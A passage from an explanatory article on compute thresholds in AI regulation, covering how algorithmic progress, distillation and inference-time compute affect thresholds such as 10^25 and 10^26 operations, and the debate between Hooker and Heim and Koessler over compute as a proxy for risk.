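Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, through better data, designs and training methods. One estimate that Rahman uses, by Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. Other estimates are as high as a factor of 60. At the lower rate, training that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years. At the higher rate, that drop will happen in less than seven months.

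This can leave a leading model below a threshold meant for leading models. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Rahman cites Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5. If that is correct, GPT-5 was well above the EU threshold but below the 10^26 that California, New York and Illinois chose. OpenAI hasn't published the actual figure.

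A regulator would notice the problem when models below the threshold began to match earlier models above it in tests, and could then lower the threshold. To keep up with a threefold yearly improvement, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. Many more companies would then have to comply, and a cluster with only a few thousand H100s could cross the threshold within a month.

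#### Distillation

Distilling a small model from a larger one can produce the same mismatch without any new discovery. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that distillation can save up to about 90 percent of the training compute, and that enlarging a trained model rather than starting again can save 20 to 76 percent. They warn that these figures come from experiments that weren't designed to measure savings.

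Pistillo and Villalobos recommend accounting for the saving when calculating a reused model's compute. With the full factor of ten, a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations would count as 2 × 10^25 and cross the EU threshold. But the regulator would need to know that the developer had used distillation, which it can't learn from the small model's chips. A fixed factor would also treat poor distilled models as if they were very capable.

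Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that under EU law, a distilled model below 10^25 operations can still count as having high-impact capabilities on the basis of benchmarks or other technical tools. The Commission would have to test the model or obtain reliable results from someone else, which takes more work than reading a compute figure. California's definition of a frontier model has no such alternative to its compute threshold.

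#### Compute spent on answers

A developer can also improve results after training by using more compute on each answer. The model might write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and select the best. This compute is used during inference, so it doesn't add to the training total.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then match one trained with 10^26 on some tasks. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the improved answer would cost $1 to $10. That is affordable for one difficult problem but too expensive for a free chatbot with millions of users, so inference compute is a bigger concern for harms that need only a few very good answers.

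The gains from extra inference compute have limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a GPT-4-level model might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. Getting past such plateaus takes substantial research.

Cloud companies can measure how many chip-hours a customer spends on inference, so they might notice a sharp rise in the computing used for each answer. Basing a threshold on that measurement is harder, because the total would depend on how people use the model as well as on how the developer trained it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one for some systems. The lower threshold would cover some of the models that extra inference makes more capable, but regulators would have to decide which ones, and more developers would face the rules.

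### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in July 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One objection is that scaling laws predict how well a model will continue a text, not which useful or dangerous abilities it will have. Researchers also base many of these laws on fewer than 100 models. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved fairly predictably with scale, while others have been erratic.

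Her clearest example of rapid change comes from small models. Among those with up to 13 billion parameters, the best daily scores on a public leaderboard rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. This is good evidence of progress but weaker evidence against compute thresholds, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. A developer can train a small model on so much data that it takes more operations than an older, larger one.

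Total training compute also doesn't measure safety work. Two models can take the same number of operations to train even if only one developer trained its model to refuse dangerous requests. The biology model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the limit of 10^23 operations in Executive Order 14110 by a factor of six, but in Hooker's view it didn't clearly pose more risk than earlier models.

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk. Training compute is related to how well a model predicts its data, which is related to its abilities, which are related to risk, but none of these relationships is exact. They defend compute only as a first filter for selecting models to examine more closely. They think the choice of safeguards should then be based on tests of what the model can do.

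Heim and Koessler defend the filter mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, while tests of a model's abilities have to wait until the model exists. A developer may also be able to change a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable. Heim and Koessler compare the filter to EU law on online platforms, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks. The number of users helps the regulator decide which platforms to examine, though it doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

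This answers Hooker's complaint about harmless models above the threshold well, since including one means only some testing and paperwork. It answers her concern about dangerous models below the threshold less well, because a model that the filter misses may never be examined more closely. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. It was written when GPT-4 was current, and the GPT-5 estimate suggests that this isn't always true. A threshold of 10^25 would still have caught GPT-5, so GPT-5 is a stronger objection to the American threshold than to using compute at all.

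The argument for a first filter also doesn't justify every hardware control. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says compute thresholds should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is an even less direct measure of risk than a model's abilities. A chip that permanently stopped training at 10^26 operations would enforce a threshold of that kind. One that paused training until a regulator had examined the developer's plans would be closer to a filter, though a long delay could have much the same effect as a ban.

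Some of Hooker's criticisms have become weaker since 2024. She complained that governments hadn't specified how to count operations, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines do so in some detail. She also wrote that no deployed model met the 10^26 threshold and only a handful would meet the EU's threshold of 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26.

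Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler say it isn't obvious which way to move it. Raising the threshold would spare smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, but it could also exempt models more capable than those the law originally covered.

Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts automatically. Regulators could rank each year's models on several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 percent, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to median income. The number of models to examine would be much easier to predict. But a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would be examined, because the ranking would depend on what its competitors released. A regulator would also have no fixed number of operations to convert into chips, so it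 couldn't tell in advance which clusters to watch.
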